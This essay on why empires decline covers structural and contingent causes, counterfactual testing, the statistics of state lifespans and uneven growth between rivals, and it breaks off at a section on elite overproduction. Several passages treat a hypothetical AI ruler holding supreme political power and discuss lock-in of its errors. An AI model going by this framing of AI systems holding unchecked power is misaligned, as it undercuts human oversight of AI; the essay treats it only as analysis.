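# Why Empires Decline, and Which Causes Would Still Act on an AI Ruler

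## What counts as a structural or a contingent cause of decline

Historians explain the decline of empires in two broad ways. Some point to impersonal forces, such as rivals whose economies grow faster, a treasury that can no longer pay the army, epidemics or a worsening climate. Others point to events tied to particular rulers, such as a bad decision, an early death or a war between heirs. Most historians combine the two but disagree about how much each mattered, and so about whether the empire would have declined anyway under another ruler or with better luck. A further question is which of these causes would still act if the ruler were an AI system that was more capable than any human and did not age. No such ruler exists, so an answer has to start from how each cause works and what conditions it needs.

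The end of Tsarist Russia shows how hard it can be to weigh structural causes against contingent ones. Russia went to war in August 1914, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, ending a three-century-old dynasty. Holquist (2017), in *The Russian Revolution as Continuum and Context and Yes,—as Revolution*, traces the dispute among historians. Michael Karpovich thought that the empire on the eve of war had prospects of becoming a constitutional state, while the orthodox Soviet view was that revolution was inevitable. Leopold Haimson, writing in the 1960s, is usually described as the chief "pessimist", who believed the empire was doomed even without a war. Holquist finds that label too simple, since Haimson described a process in which 1914 lay roughly halfway between the revolutions of 1905 and 1917. Stadelmann (2022), in *Structural Problems, Personal Failure or Just Contingency?*,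 sides with Karpovich, arguing that the monarchy was changing slowly but successfully and that there would have been no Bolshevik revolution without the war.

According to *Russian Empire* (2014), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Russia's growth before 1914 alarmed German military planners, and by the end of 1916 Russian factories were producing more munitions than German ones. These facts fit badly with the idea that a backward country simply broke under strain. The article blames the way events at the front interacted with a strained political order at home. During the retreat of 1915, the army command ordered a scorched-earth policy, which helped drive millions of people from their homes (more than six million by 1917) and spread typhus and cholera. A broad coalition in parliament demanded a government that had the country's confidence. Nicholas refused, dismissed many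 of his moderate ministers and took command of the army himself. A second article in the encyclopedia describes some scholars' view that telegrams from six of his seven front commanders did more to make him abdicate than the crowds in the street. His brother, Grand Duke Mikhail, then declined the throne. On that reading, the outcome of the monarchy's last days depended on the decisions of a few generals and Mikhail.

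### Empire, decline and fall

An empire is a large state in which a centre rules formerly separate peoples or territories, though many writers use the word loosely for any dominant power. Decline is a lasting loss of power, either relative (against rivals) or absolute (against the state's own past). A state whose economy grows by 1 percent a year while its rival's grows by 3 percent is in relative decline even though it is getting richer. Decline can also affect only part of an empire. Bowman (2015) notes in *Forces and motives that cause the rise and fall of empires* that under Constantine the Roman east still looked vigorous while parts of the west did not.

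A state falls when it ceases to exist as an independent political unit, which can happen without earlier decline. If the German planners were right about Russia, the Romanov empire was close to such a case, because its power was rising until shortly before it fell.

### The replacement test

A cause of decline is structural if it would have produced much the same outcome under most other rulers and most other plausible sequences of events. To test a proposed cause, a historian can hold it fixed, imagine many histories with a different ruler or a different plausible sequence of events, and ask whether the outcome still follows in each. If it follows in *k* of *N* histories, the ratio *k*/*N* is a rough measure of how structural the cause is, with a ratio near 1 indicating a structural cause. A low ratio means that the cause produced the outcome only in combination with something particular,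 such as one man's decision or the date of a death. That particular thing is a contingent cause, because removing it or altering it slightly changes the outcome. Nobody can compute *k*/*N* for a real empire, but a historian who uses the ratio has to say what varies and what stays fixed.

Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, describes a case in which Diane Kunz asks whether the United States would have taken over the fighting in Vietnam if John Kennedy had lived and won the 1964 election instead of Lyndon Johnson. Kunz concluded that little would have changed. Kennedy had been thinking of withdrawing some troops, but only because his advisers reported that existing aid was enough for victory, and within months the same advisers saw that it was not. Maar pairs this case with an essay on Mikhail Gorbachev that reaches the opposite conclusion about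 the Soviet collapse.

The test draws on the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem's *Historical Contingency* (1997), which proposed that an outcome is contingent in proportion to its sensitivity to initial conditions. In Maar's account of Ben-Menahem's definitions, an outcome is necessary to the extent that many different chains of causes lead to the same type of event, and contingent to the extent that similar starting points lead to dissimilar events. Human death is the extreme case of necessity, since every course of life leads to it. Almost everything historians study lies between the extremes, so "structural" and "contingent" name the two ends of a scale. The definition also separates contingency from chance. A highly contingent event still has causes, and even a fully deterministic process can be so sensitive that a slight change at the start leads to a different outcome.

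How contingent an outcome is depends on how broadly the "type of event" is defined. Nicholas's abdication in March 1917, in favour of a brother who refused the throne, was very contingent, but it was much less contingent that the Russian autocracy would end or change beyond recognition at some time in the first half of the century. Two historians can disagree about inevitability merely because one means the narrow event and the other means the broad one. Ben-Menahem (2016), in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, accepts that such claims depend on how the event is described, but maintains that evidence can confirm or disconfirm them once the description is settled.

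Sterelny (2016), in *Contingency and History*, compared robust with fragile histories and found that command-and-control institutions are one important source of contingency, while population-level processes structured by relatively stable institutions are one important source of robustness. The likely reason is that individual decisions average out in large populations. When millions of peasants decide separately whether to sell grain, one peasant's change of mind barely affects the total, but when one man decides whether to dismiss a government, no other decisions offset his. Empires contain both kinds of process, which is a good reason not to expect decline to be equally contingent in all of them.

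### Triggers and vulnerabilities

A breakdown usually needs both an event that sets it off (the trigger) and a prior condition that made the state unable to absorb that event (the vulnerability). The trigger can be contingent even when the vulnerability is structural. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 surprised the Russian political elite and could easily have failed, but the regime was already known to be weak. In July, several of the tsar's own ministers predicted that a war might end in its collapse.

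A contingent event can trigger an outcome that is nearly structural. Suppose, for illustration, that a state is so brittle that any large shock would bring it down, and that the chance of such a shock is 5 percent each year. The chance that the state falls within *n* years is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40 percent over ten years and 92 percent over fifty. Nobody could predict which shock would bring it down or when, but the fall is close to certain if the brittleness lasts. The state would more likely than not survive if reform cured the brittleness within ten years.

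Much of the dispute over 1917 is about this distinction. Stadelmann thinks Russia's vulnerability was shrinking, so the date of the war mattered enormously. Anyone who thinks it was lasting or growing will regard the war as one of many shocks that might have brought the empire down. The war was also not purely accidental. German planners wanted it early because Russia was growing so fast, and Russian ministers feared that backing down again would lose the empire its rank as a great power. Some war of this kind was therefore much less contingent than the assassination that set this one off.

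### Testing causes without rerunning history

All of this relies on histories that never happened, which many historians have refused to consider. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian "should never deal in speculations about what did not happen", and E. H. Carr dismissed the practice as a parlour game. Their objection has force, because nobody can rerun Russian history without the war to see what would have happened.

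A historian who says that the war caused the revolution in Russia is also making a claim about what would have happened without the war. Lebow (2009) concludes that counterfactuals are the only way to probe a cause, because history cannot be rerun. But Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, identifies two strategies for when experiments are impossible. The analyst can imagine the case without the cause or find real cases in which the cause differs. Fearon argues that the analyst needs these additional cases because a single case has too few degrees of freedom for a valid inference. Degrees of freedom equal the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one, so one case with one proposed cause gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

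*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) offers six standards for imagined cases. An imagined case should change one specified cause at a time, and its assumptions should contradict neither each other nor that change. It should rewrite as little established history as possible. It should be consistent with well-supported theory and with well-supported statistics. Finally, it should have implications that researchers can check against other evidence.

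The standard of changing one cause at a time is hard to meet because the outcome can depend on how the cause is removed. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, Virmajoki (2020) gives the example of his breakfast. What he would have eaten without oatmeal depends on whether he skipped the shopping or his children finished the packet. Removing the First World War raises the same problem. If the assassin misses, little else in Russia changes, but if Nicholas backs down, the humiliation may itself do damage. Virmajoki advises picking the change that has no separate effect on the outcome. Tetlock and Belkin also worried that every school of thought would produce counterfactuals to suit itself. Virmajoki is less troubled by this and would rather map the range of histories that each theory allows than defend a single one, which is also the more sensible way to use a replacement test.

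Comparing real cases provides a check on imagined ones. The Habsburg, German and Ottoman monarchies also fell during or soon after the First World War, under different rulers, which counts against explanations that rest mainly on the character of Nicholas II. The historian A. H. M. Jones reasoned similarly when he compared the western half of the Roman Empire with the eastern half, which survived. But the dynastic empires may have shared some other feature that caused their fall, in which case the comparison would wrongly attribute it to the war. Fearon shows that a causal reading of any such comparison also depends on a counterfactual assumption that if the cases had differed in the cause under study, their other causes would not have differed systematically.

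Random assignment would guarantee that a change of ruler was unrelated to the state of politics, and accidents sometimes come close. In 1920 King Alexander of Greece died of a monkey bite, and Winston Churchill believed that the war between Greece and Turkey need not have happened if the king had lived. The bite had nothing to do with Greek politics, so any sharp change afterwards is better evidence of a ruler's effect than a change after a deposition would be. Researchers call such an accident a natural experiment. A large collection of sudden deaths can provide stronger evidence than a single case.

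### What an AI ruler would be

An AI ruler is a hypothetical AI system, or a set of copies of one, that holds supreme political power, exceeds human ability and does not age. There are three arrangements to distinguish. In the first, a single system makes the decisions. In the second, many copies rule together, each with its own tasks and information. In the third, a human ruler stays in office while AI systems advise, administer and enforce. Strictly, the third has a human ruler rather than an AI one, but it is the closest to present arrangements.

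The replacement test cannot treat an AI ruler as just another substitute. Virmajoki's example of a far-fetched counterfactual is Napoleon with missiles, and an AI system on Nicholas's throne is also far-fetched. He defends such counterfactuals in principle but admits that in practice there may be no cases to compare them with. The remaining option is to identify each cause's enabling condition, a fact about the ruler or its surroundings that the cause needs in order to work. Five such conditions matter most.

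Disputed inheritances and the failing judgement of old kings depend on human rulers ageing and dying. Some succession crises have other causes, since Nicholas II was alive and only 48 when his generals abandoned him.

Rulers also misjudge because they reason poorly, have poor information, or both. Greater ability should reduce errors of reasoning, but it helps less when officials give the ruler false reports.

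Empires govern through delegates who have interests of their own. *The Causes of Disintegration and Fall of Empires* (Eisenstadt, 1961) describes how rulers of centralised empires had to appoint loyal officials, pay them and keep hostile aristocrats from winning them over, but also give them enough independence to do their work. The telegrams of 1917 came from delegates of this kind.

Most empires face independent rivals, and uneven growth and the spread of weapons and techniques could threaten them only because those rivals exist. Every state so far has also depended on finite resources in a changing environment. The rulers Eisenstadt describes needed a continuous flow of money and manpower just to keep their administration running, and they could not control the harvests and epidemics that affected that flow.

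The three arrangements change these conditions differently. A single AI ruler would not die of old age but might still need delegates, human or artificial. Copies of an AI could start with the same goals and serve as each other's delegates, but whether they would keep agreeing is an open question. A human ruler with AI servants would still die, and would depend on these new delegates for everything.

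Whether a cause is structural is therefore a separate question from whether it would act on an AI ruler. The risk of a disputed succession is structural, because every human dynasty has to replace its dead, whoever is ruling. Yet a ruler that never aged would remove much of that risk. Nicholas's refusal of a broader government in 1915 was contingent, since another tsar might well have given way. An AI ruler capable of misjudgement could make the same sort of error, and with no heir to reverse it, the error might last. Writers on AI discuss this danger as lock-in, a state of affairs in which some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change. Sterelny's finding suggests that a state under one AI system, as an extreme case of command and control, could follow a more contingent course than any past empire, one that depended heavily on the system's initial goals.

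## What the lifespans of states and reigns reveal about causes

Hundreds of states have ended, and how long they lasted gives some information about why. Researchers study these lifespans with survival analysis, a family of methods that grew out of medical studies of how long patients live. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, which here is the chance that a state that has lasted until now will end in the next year. The most important question is whether that chance changes as a state ages.

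If the hazard is a constant *h*, the share of states that last at least *t* years is S(*t*) = exp(−*ht*), and the average lifespan is 1/*h*. An average of 220 years, for example, means a hazard of 1/220, or about 0.45 percent a year. The share of states that reach their hundredth year is then exp(−100/220), or 63 percent. A state that has stood for 300 years also has a 63 percent chance of lasting another century. Statisticians call such a distribution memoryless because a state's age does not affect its chance of surviving a given number of additional years.

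Suppose instead that a state's annual risk of ending rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 percent over its first 200 years and then stays there. A new state would have a 78 percent chance of surviving its first century, while a 200-year-old state would have only a 50 percent chance of surviving another century.

The usual reading is that a constant hazard suggests external shocks, such as invasions or droughts, that strike young and old states alike, while a rising hazard suggests that something inside the state wears out. The hazard could also fall with age if survival made states stronger. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, attributes to Nassim Taleb the idea that human ventures, including civilisations, "age" in reverse.

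### Constant risk or ageing

People compared states to living bodies long before there was any data. Herodotus wrote of the Persian empire this way before 400 BC, according to *What are patterns of rise and decline?*, and Edward Gibbon and Oswald Spengler later took up the theme.

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found a mean lifespan of 220 years. The lifespans fitted an exponential distribution well, so an empire's risk of collapse did not appear to depend on its age.

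A larger sample gave the same result. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, used 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years, a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, and the median is the mean times ln 2, which here would be 207. A formal test gave a p-value of 0.71, which, as Ciliberti points out, means only that the data contain no significant evidence against an exponential distribution. The test was also lenient, because he estimated the distribution's mean from the same lifespans he was testing.

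Ciliberti also tracked each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived ones shrank during the last fifth of their lives but were still large when they collapsed. He infers that a rare outside event, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, was the more likely cause of a large empire's end. But territory is a poor guide to internal health, because an empire can keep all its provinces while its treasury empties.

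Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ageing in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They analysed 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. A second database, with 291 polities, gave a similar result. In humans, the risk of death doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The levelling off in risk allows a few states to last a very long time.

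Scheffer and colleagues propose four mechanisms: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Any of these could build up over generations and leave a state less able to absorb a shock. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author, describes droughts and catastrophes as triggers that work or fail depending on a society's internal dynamics.

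The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States provide some separate evidence. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) recounts that these maize farmers went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, or one every 195 years on average. Each recovery was slower than the one before, a pattern that systems theorists call "critical slowing down" and regard as a warning that a system is losing resilience. Four crises in one region are a weak basis for a general law, but they are evidence about what was happening inside a society, which start and end dates alone cannot provide.

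### What counts as a state and as its end

Differences in sample size and period explain part of the disagreement. Arbesman's sample has only 41 lifespans, so a modest rise in the hazard would be hard to tell from no rise. Luke Kemp, who compiled the main dataset for the 2023 analysis, also objects that Arbesman's sample leaves out every empire after 600 CE and some before it. But Ciliberti's sample is less limited in both size and coverage, and it still fits a constant hazard.

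The two results are compatible for states older than 200 years, because a hazard that levels off at that age produces an exponential curve from then on. They differ over the first two centuries, where the choice between "empires" and "states" may matter a great deal. Ciliberti's empires had on average already reached two-thirds of their maximum size at their official start, and his model suggests that they had begun growing about 30 years earlier. A polity usually enters a list of empires after it has beaten its neighbours. If young states are safer than old ones, such a list would miss part of their safest period and make the hazard look flatter.

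The end of a state is harder to define than its beginning. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) gives dates for more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. It defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and extract resources from them by coercion. The dates follow common expert opinion, but experts in different fields mean different things by an ending. In MOROS, an ending can be the collapse of a whole society, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another.

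China from 221 BCE to 1912 CE can be counted as a single state that lasted over 2,100 years or, as in one study, as 22 dynasties, which would average 97 years each if they had followed one another without gaps or overlaps. Ciliberti's data treat every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire but count Rome and Byzantium as one, although Byzantium changed its ruling family many times. A dynasty ends when a family loses the throne, so a dataset full of dynasties partly measures how long families hold power. In a BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2024), Kemp and his co-authors reported that the ageing trend remained when they excluded dynasties. That answers the most obvious objection, but the remaining cases still mix collapses with changes of constitution. Kemp lists separating collapse from the mere replacement of an elite among the most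 useful next steps for the dataset.

### Rulers fall more often than states

A state can survive the violent deaths of many rulers, as the Roman Empire did for more than four centuries. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) covers the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, 43 of whom died by murder, by suicide or in battle, about one every ten years.

The violent deaths fitted a power law, in which the hazard is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is time on the throne. If the deaths had followed no pattern, the hazard would have been constant. Among emperors who were liable to a violent death at all, the fitted rate fell from about 0.38 a year at the end of the first year to 0.04 at the end of the tenth. After 13 years it jumped sharply, then began to fall again. The jump is uncertain because it rests on the minority of emperors who reigned that long, and the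 researchers chose the year that made the curve fit best. They only speculate about what caused it.

Emperors who inherited the throne tended to last longer than other emperors. Inheritance may have protected them by giving them a claim that others accepted. It may also have been more common in calm periods, when any emperor would have been safer. When Ramos and colleagues added the Byzantine emperors, bringing the total to 175, the estimated share who would never have faced a violent death rose from about 25 to 40 percent, and the hazard switched between rising and falling several more times.

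In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood reports joint work finding that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. That is a hazard of ln 2/10, or about 7 percent a year, roughly 15 times the rate at which the empires in Arbesman's data collapsed.

The constant hazard is surprising because an emperor's risk of natural death must have risen with age. Other risks may have fallen enough to roughly offset this, as an emperor removed his rivals and placed loyal men in office. If so, a ruler who did not age would face a falling hazard, and how long such a ruler lasted would depend on the political dangers that remained. The state's own hazard would fall only to the extent that rulers' deaths had been setting off the crises that ended states.

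### From a curve to a cause

Hidden differences between states can also distort the curve. Demographers call an individual's risk of death relative to others in the population "frailty", and *Frailty or resilience?*, a paper on health in medieval London, explains how unobserved frailty can mislead anyone who infers risk from a mixed population. The same applies to states. Suppose half of all states face a constant hazard of 1 percent a year and the other half 0.2 percent. The average hazard starts at 0.6 percent. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is 0.33 percent, although no state has become safer.

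The plateau that Scheffer and colleagues found is poor evidence that old states stop ageing. Individual states may keep weakening after 200 years while the early loss of the frailest ones holds down the average risk of ending.

Mixing states with different constant hazards can only make the average hazard fall with age, but gaps in the historical record could create a false rise. Suppose every state has a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and historians know of all the states that lasted at least 200 years, half of those that lasted 100, a quarter of those that lasted 50, and so on in proportion. Among the recorded states, the hazard would be about 0.16 percent at age 50, 0.28 percent at age 100 and 0.5 percent from age 200 onwards, even though no state's actual hazard changed as it aged.

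Losses in the real record are probably smaller than that, which would produce a shorter or smaller rise. Some loss is still likely, because MOROS includes only states whose institutions could work without the ruler's charisma, and a conqueror's realm that broke up at his death might well not qualify. Short-lived states also had less time to leave inscriptions, coins and chronicles.

Pooling can also hide real variety. Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, fitted a separate curve to the duration of political regimes in each of 48 African countries. The risk of regime change rose and then fell in 27 countries, fell and then rose in 11, and only rose or only fell in the rest. Regimes lasted between five and ten years on average, so many countries can have supplied only a few durations, and the shape for any one country is uncertain. Even so, a single curve for all 48 would have described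 few of them well.

Even an accurate curve would fit several causes. Ciliberti explains the constant hazard partly by what biologists call the Red Queen effect, in which competitors keep adapting, so an empire has to keep improving just to hold its place. Such an empire could learn a great deal over the centuries and be no safer at the end. A rising hazard also fits several causes. Soil exhaustion or growing inequality could produce it, while the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* generates lifespans of about 200 years from competition for elite positions.

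In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that elites capture a state's resources for themselves, that the resulting inequality corrodes the state from within, and that more democratic societies last longer. He uses "Goliath" for the large, exploitative hierarchies that have come to organise human society. Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* explains that the metaphor refers to how the features that make such a state look strong, like autocracy and social complexity, conceal weaknesses.

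Reviewers disagreed about how well such a broad theory works. Ed Simon, in the New York Times, contrasted the book's massive data set with the handful of examples in Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. In the Irish Times, Andrew Lynch placed the book in the "great unifying theory" genre, under a headline that called it powerful but uneven. The data set's size helps the theory less than it seems to, because hundreds of lifespans can show whether the risk to states rises with age, but as of 2024 MOROS did not record why any state ended. To test the claim about inequality, researchers would need to compare more and less equal states of the same age, facing similar rivals, and see which ended sooner.

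## Uneven growth and the spread of techniques to rivals

An empire can lose power even if nothing inside it gets worse, because its rivals may grow faster. Two books base general accounts of decline on this fact. *War and Change in World Politics*, by the political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981), uses cases from ancient Greece to the Cold War. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, by the historian Paul Kennedy (1987), covers the five centuries after 1500. The idea is much older. Gilpin quotes Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta.

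### The argument step by step

The first premise is that a state's power depends on its resources compared with those of its rivals. The Netherlands was richer in the mid-eighteenth century than it had been a hundred years earlier, but it was much less powerful because France and Britain had grown more. Kennedy makes the same point about Britain, which is far richer today than in its Victorian prime, even though its share of world output has fallen from about 25 percent to about 3 percent. Wealth matters because it pays for armies and fleets, and in long wars between coalitions the side with the stronger productive base has usually won. Military power lags economic power, by roughly half a century in Kennedy's estimate, because a fast-growing country often prefers getting rich to buying weapons.

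Countries also grow at different rates, and the leader is often not the fastest. New techniques appear in particular places and suit some countries better than others. Steam power, ironmaking and textiles favoured Britain, while the electrical, steel and chemical industries later favoured Germany. Gilpin adds that growth tends to follow an S-shaped curve, an idea he takes from the economist Harvey Leibenstein. An economy grows slowly while its methods are primitive, then quickly as it imports better ones, then slowly again once it has caught up and has to rely on new inventions. A leader has usually reached the slow last phase while its most dangerous rivals are still growing quickly.

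Those rivals can grow fast partly because the leader's advantages spread to them. A latecomer can adopt the newest proven methods without paying for the failed experiments that led to them, and it often has lower wages and untapped resources. The leader has old equipment to write off and established interests that resist change. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the latecomer's position "the advantages of backwardness". Leon Trotsky gave the example of a people who go straight from bows to rifles.

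The last premise is that the cost of holding a dominant position does not fall as the lead shrinks. Stronger rivals force the leader to spend more for the same security, and its allies have little reason to pay their share because the leader will defend them anyway. Kennedy notes that Britain spent far more on defence in 1910 than in 1865 yet felt less secure. He calls this danger "imperial overstretch", meaning that a state's interests and obligations exceed its power to defend them all at once. The argument requires only that the burden grow relative to the leader's shrinking advantage, so it can hold even though, as Gilpin concedes, defence has generally taken a smaller share of national income in the modern world than it used to.

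If all four premises hold, the lead eventually disappears even when rulers make no mistakes. A mature economy may grow as fast as its institutions and technology allow and still lose ground to a rival that grows faster by copying it. The leader can spend more on defence, which leaves less for investment, or withdraw from distant commitments, which gives up some of the position it wanted to protect. Gilpin calls uneven growth a "law", but he means a tendency that other developments may counteract, and he does not claim to predict when any particular state will be overtaken.

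### How long a lead lasts

A simple formula shows how quickly uneven growth can end a lead. Suppose the leader's output is R times its rival's, and the two grow at constant, continuously compounded rates. The rival catches up after T years, when R × exp(g_leader × T) = exp(g_rival × T). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(R) / (g_rival − g_leader).

With a fourfold lead and a gap of 3 percentage points, T is 1.386/0.03, or about 46 years. If the gap were 30 points, far beyond anything large national economies have sustained, T would be under 5 years.

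| Leader's initial advantage | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 69 years | 23 years | 2.3 years |
| Fourfold | 139 years | 46 years | 4.6 years |
| Eightfold | 208 years | 69 years | 6.9 years |

The time a rival needs to catch up depends on the logarithm of the leader's initial advantage, so a large lead protects less than one might expect. If the rival's growth rate is 3 percentage points higher, doubling a fourfold lead to eightfold adds only 23 years, while keeping the fourfold lead and cutting the growth gap to 1 point adds 93.

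The formula's main weakness is that it assumes constant growth rates. A rival that grows by copying should slow down as it runs out of things to copy, as the S-shaped curve implies. If the rival in the example grows 3 percentage points faster than the leader until it reaches half the leader's output, and only 1 point faster after that, it needs 23 years for the first stage and 69 for the second, or 92 in all. If its growth falls to the leader's rate before it draws level, it never catches up.

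Population affects how far copying can take a rival. A country with four times as many people as the leader can match its total output by producing a quarter as much per person. A country with half as many people has to produce twice as much per person, which no country can do by imitation alone.

### How techniques reach rivals

Techniques most commonly spread to rivals through trade. A leader earns money by selling machinery and investing abroad, which also equips its future competitors. Gilpin thinks an open world market first concentrates wealth in the most efficient economy, then gradually spreads growth to new centres. Closing the market would slow this spread, but the leader would lose the profits that help pay for its position.

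Imitation requires less contact, since a competitor can study a finished product or just learn that something is possible. By the 1980s South Korea, Taiwan and other Asian economies with far lower labour costs were imitating Japan, itself a famous imitator.

Skilled people also carry techniques with them when they move. Britain tried by law to keep textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater left for the United States, having memorized the design of the latest spinning machinery. A government can also hire skilled foreigners, as Japan did in the late nineteenth century with engineers, teachers and military instructors. If the owner of a technique will not sell it, a rival can sometimes get it by spying. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

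Empires have also taught their enemies through war and conquest. The Mongols acquired Chinese metalworking, Germanic peoples learned Roman military methods, and European colonial governments trained subjects who later used that training against them. The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that power therefore tends to move from the centre of a group of states to its edge. The Greek cities lost their independence to Macedon and Rome, and the Italian city-states were overtaken by France and Spain. Gilpin suggests that a state is best placed when it is close enough to the centre to learn from it but far enough away to avoid its wars. Toynbee's examples suggest a pattern, but he chose striking successes, and most states on the edge of a great power never overtook it.

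### What slows the spread

Gilpin believes that states can delay the spread of a technique but cannot prevent it. One of his examples, the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon Greek fire, fits this claim awkwardly. In 812 the Bulgars captured a stock of the liquid and 36 of the tubes that sprayed it, but there is no sign that they ever used them. They apparently lacked crews who knew how to prepare and handle the weapon. Such tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, often spreads only when the people who have it move or teach others.

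Governments in late imperial China, premodern Japan and early modern Europe at times restricted advanced weapons because they feared that armed commoners might upset the social order. The Ottomans, by contrast, adopted firearms early. Economic requirements can also prevent adoption, and they have grown. According to Gilpin, premodern peoples could usually adopt a new weapon without a sophisticated economy, whereas a modern state needs an industrial and scientific base. But much of the underlying science is now public, so it is harder for a leading state to keep a technique secret from rivals that have such a base.

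In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force has to change its structure, training and habits to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits tend to favour states that are already rich and strong. Innovations that demand a great deal of reorganisation can hurt an established power, because its officers have built their careers on the old methods, and a younger or more flexible force may adapt first.

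Aircraft carriers are one of his cases. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies had gone further in building fleets around them. Few navies since then have been able to pay for large carriers and learn how to fight with them. A leader can therefore lose its advantage to one or two capable rivals while remaining far ahead of everyone else. One such rival is enough to end its dominance, so how fast the best learner acquires a technique may matter more than how fast the technique spreads on average.

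### Three objections

Leaders sometimes grow faster than their followers for a long time. This can happen through increasing returns, in which success makes further success easier. A large producer spreads its fixed costs over more sales, its profits pay for more research, and talented people move to where the best work is being done. The gap in the catch-up formula then becomes negative, and the lead widens. In Kennedy's own history, Europe entered an upward spiral of economic growth and military improvement from the sixteenth century that eventually carried it ahead of every other region.

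Gilpin answers that growth spreads in the long run, but that can take several centuries, which is longer than most empires last. In the meantime, uneven growth led Spain, the Netherlands and France each to lose ground to other European states, which had similar institutions and could learn from them quickly. States outside Europe posed much less of a threat for most of the period. A leader's safety may therefore depend more on whether it has close competitors than on how widely techniques spread.

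The political scientist Henry Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, objects that Kennedy treats growth as something that just happens to states. Nau argues that governments compete through domestic reform, and he credits Ronald Reagan's economic policies with American growth of 4.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1989. That figure overstates the policies' effect, because the period starts just after a severe recession, when an economy can grow by putting idle workers and factories back to use. Nau's general point is still sound, and it is a stronger objection to Kennedy than to Gilpin, who gives a large role to whether property rights and other institutions reward productive work.

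Uneven growth therefore depends partly on who governs. If a better government adds a percentage point to the leader's growth rate in the earlier example, the gap falls from 3 points to 2 and the lead lasts 69 years instead of 46. In the replacement test, a change of ruler could move the date of decline by decades. It would have much less effect on rivals' growth, so most rulers would still lose the lead unless they could raise their own growth enough to close the gap. War on the Rocks (2015) recounts the charge that Kennedy's account was determinist and neglected choice and chance. Kennedy had already rejected "crude economic determinism" and accepted that geography, morale, alliances and individual folly all affect results.

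Kennedy's forecasts have a mixed record. In 1987 he saw the balance of production shifting away from the Soviet Union, the United States and western Europe and towards Japan and China. The Soviet Union broke up within five years. But Nau points out that Russia kept declining after losing its empire, which suggests that military overstretch was not the only cause. Japan's long expansion stopped in the early 1990s, and the United States regained its dominance for a decade. Kennedy (2023) admits in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux* that his book might have been badly timed if it had come out in 1991.

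Kennedy's critics were less accurate about China. Nau thought in 2001 that China might well fall further behind the United States, but by 2023 Kennedy could write that it might already have the larger economy. Kennedy also observed that Japan had only half the American population in 1988, while China's is much larger. That difference helps explain why rapid catch-up made China a more serious rival than Japan, but it was just as visible in 1987, when many people expected Japan to lead.

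These results support the general claim more than they support anyone's ability to apply it. The prediction that some rival will eventually overtake a leader is broad, and because it allows for a delay of half a century, it is also hard to refute. Kennedy and Nau were both wrong on the narrower question of which rival will do so and when.

### The condition the mechanism needs

Uneven growth and the spread of techniques can displace a leader only if it faces independent rivals that control their own resources, have some access to the leader's techniques and can put them to use. Imperial China limited this danger for long periods. According to the historian Mark Elvin, whose account Gilpin follows, China usually stayed a step ahead of its neighbours in military and economic skills. It also settled its southern frontier itself, so the rapid growth possible in a less developed region strengthened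 the empire instead of a rival. Conquest can also remove independent rivals, but only for as long as the empire holds them, since subject peoples learn from their rulers too and may break away.

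## Fiscal strain and elite overproduction

An empire with no dangerous rival can still break down from within. According to structural-demographic theory, such breakdowns begin with population growth, which impoverishes ordinary people, enlarges the elite and drains the treasury at the same time. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, developed it with Sergey Nefedov in *Secular Cycles* (2009) and wrote a popular account, *End Times* (2023). The theory's best-known idea is elite overproduction, which means that the number of people seeking elite positions outgrows the number of positions.

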